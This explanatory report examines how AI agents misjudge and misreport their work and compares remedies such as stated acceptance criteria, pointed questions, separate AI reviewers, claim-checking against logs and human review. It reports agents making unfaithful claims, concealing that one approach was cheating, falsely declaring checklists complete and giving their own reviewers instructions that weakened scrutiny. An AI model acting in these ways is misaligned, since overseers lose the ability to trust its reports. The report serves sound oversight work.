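Suppose a workflow accepts every patch rated 70% or higher and sends the rest to a person. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, where about 70% of patches failed on average, this workflow would have accepted 72% of the failed patches with ordinary review and 45% with adversarial review. Ordinary review cost $0.23 per patch, and adversarial review cost $0.52.

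| Per 100 patches | Ordinary review | Adversarial review |
|---|---|---|
| Failed patches accepted | about 50 | about 32 |
| Share of accepted patches that work, if no good patch is held back | 38% | 48% |
| The same share, if good patches are held back as often as bad ones | 30% | 30% |
| Patches sent to a person | at least 20 | at least 38 |
| Cost of the reviews | $23 | $52 |

Adversarial review stops about 18 more failures for an extra $29, or roughly $1.60 each. Whether it is worth the extra money depends on how many of the 30 good patches it also holds back. In the closest published figure, 11% of estimates for successful attempts were below 30%, but this pools all the study's methods and uses a much lower cutoff. The table therefore shows results under two assumptions. Even under the favourable one, fewer than half of the accepted patches work.

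"Work" here means passing the tests. If maintainers would reject half of the patches that pass, as METR found on a related benchmark, at most about a quarter of the accepted patches would be good enough to merge.

The result also depends on the people who receive the other patches. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that these patches may be harder than average, so a reviewer's usual success rate may not apply. If people fix 80% of the 38 failures that adversarial review holds back, the workflow would deliver about 60 working patches out of 100, along with the 32 failures it had already accepted.

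#### The cost of errors that reach the user

Yang and colleagues found that after a user in SWE-chat challenged an unfaithful claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times cover the agent's responses and actions but not the user's own work.

If each accepted failure took the average number of user turns and amount of agent time, spending the extra $29 on adversarial review would save about 77 turns and nearly four hours of agent time per 100 patches. This estimate is rough because the SWE-chat cases include only errors that the user noticed and the agent admitted. Useless work that nobody notices takes no further turns, but it may harm the user far more later.

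#### Overruling the agent

A self-assessment can be accurate overall and still be a poor reason to overrule an agent. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) illustrates this with 1,000 invented cases in which the agent receives a warning about its conclusion. The self-assessment is right in 920 of them, mostly because it rejects conclusions that the agent drops anyway.

Letting the self-assessment override the agent would change the outcome only in the 101 cases where it rejects a conclusion that the agent would keep. This would remove 44 bad conclusions and 57 good ones. The agent does better in this example because it can use a signal that isn't available to the self-assessment. One of the paper's suggestions is to keep the agent's decision but flag the disagreement for checking.

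#### What users notice

Users can't always make up for an agent's poor judgement. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched and interviewed 31 people new to agents as they used Operator and Manus to plan holidays, make slides and budget for personal development. Several found the agents poor at judging their own progress, limits and output quality. One described an agent that lacked the access it needed and "just was kind of circling". Another received details of courses that didn't exist, and would have preferred the agent to admit it didn't know.

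Many users did not realise when Operator had failed, and some blamed themselves. The study is too small to show how common these problems are, and both products have probably changed since.

### What to pass to the next agent

A misjudged result can spread because later agents tend to accept what they receive. Suppose one agent lays out the late invitations and reports that the file is ready, a second orders the printing and a third buys 200 stamps. The second and third agents do their jobs correctly but add to the cost of the mistake. Unless the first agent's report includes the delivery date and the reception date, the other two agents have no reason to compare them.

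A chain of five agents would succeed 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time if each agent succeeded 90% of the time and their errors were independent. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks at each handoff, treats this kind of calculation only as intuition. Later agents build on earlier results, so their errors are not independent, and an early mistake can grow.

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in the first step of an arithmetic task that Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out in stages. The error corrupted an average of 0.9 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.7 in a seven-stage chain. Retrying reproduced the error. When a tool visibly failed instead, the model did the calculation without it and the later stages were unaffected. The number of corrupted stages grows with chain length partly because the task makes each stage use the previous answer, so the figures may not apply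 to ordinary work.

An agent that reviews earlier steps may not correct their errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) offers a way to measure the effect of later stages by recording whether each one corrected a wrong answer or made a right answer wrong.

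Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes a similar failure in his own work. He had several agents try different ways to improve a score, then asked another model to merge their approaches and explain how they differed. One approach was cheating, but the model did not make this clear until he asked. By then, he had spent time having it merge and tune the results.

Yang and colleagues recommend that agents' progress records store each result with its evidence and list unfinished checks separately. They have not tested whether this helps. To help catch useless work, the record should also include the user's purpose so that the next agent can check the work against it.

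### Choosing a remedy

The hardest case for any remedy is useless work that the AI system reports accurately, for example with "I laid out all 200 invitations, and the file is ready for the printer." None of the studies covered here compares the remedies on such cases, so the middle column of this table is a judgement based on how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Can it catch accurately reported but useless work? | Main weakness |
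|---|---|---|
| Stating the purpose and acceptance criteria | Yes, if they cover the problem | The user may not foresee it |
| A pointed question at the end | Yes, if it asks about the purpose | It can cause false alarms |
| A separate AI reviewer | Yes, if it knows the purpose | A persuasive report can mislead it |
| Checking claims against the record | No | A true report passes |
| Human review | Yes, if the reviewer knows the purpose | It takes skilled time |

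**Stating the purpose** takes little effort and makes most of the other remedies more useful. For example, "Guests must have their invitations two weeks before 3 May" gives the agent and any later reviewer a definite criterion to check. But an agent can still ignore it, as the DMAIC-Bench agents ignored the results of their own checks.

A pointed question can reveal a problem that the agent did not volunteer. Greenblatt had models build a set of questions that should have taken several steps to answer, but the first version included the answer to an intermediate step. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neat sample and mentioned no problem. It identified the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. But the question has to fit the problem. "Did you complete the full instructions?" would not reveal the problem with the late invitations, because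 the agent did complete its instructions.

Questions can also mislead an agent. Greenblatt once asked a model to look for issues, and it repeatedly asked him where the issue was, though there was none. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies a more harmful version, in which agents damage correct work after a false accusation. In one of its tasks, the agent faces pressure to relax a firewall rule that is correctly blocking traffic. Getting the agent's verdict before letting it change anything is therefore safer.

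Greenblatt also tried making the agent go through a checklist before it could exit. This helped, but the agent sometimes declared the checklist complete when it was not. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive steps.

**A separate AI reviewer** gave Greenblatt a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work when he told it to be critical and not to trust existing write-ups. He found several recurring problems:

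- Persuasive write-ups convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating.
- Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to much less critical reviews.
- Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it and described the kind to look for.

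As a result, reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated achieved less but looked better. This is one practitioner's experience, and he gives no error rates. As a precaution, it still makes sense for the user or the harness to write the reviewer's instructions, and to give the reviewer the original request and the output before the agent's report.

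**Checking claims against the record** is the best-measured remedy. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim in a report with the log of the work. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

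In one case, a report said that a page had "infinite scroll", and FaithDetector found that users had to press a button to load more. There would be no false claim to flag in the report on the invitations, because the file is ready for the printer. FaithDetector could flag the report if the agent claimed that the invitations would arrive in time.

**Human review** can catch problems that nobody wrote down in advance, but a favourable report can sway people too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that, where a careless approval could do serious harm, reviewers give their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) warns that automation can leave people with only the rare, hard cases and too little practice to handle them well.

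It makes sense to apply the low-effort remedies to every task and save human review for decisions that are hard to reverse. For the invitations, the user would state when guests need them, and the harness would prompt the agent to assess whether the file serves that purpose. A person would still compare the dates before the print order goes out, even if the agent judged the file suitable.
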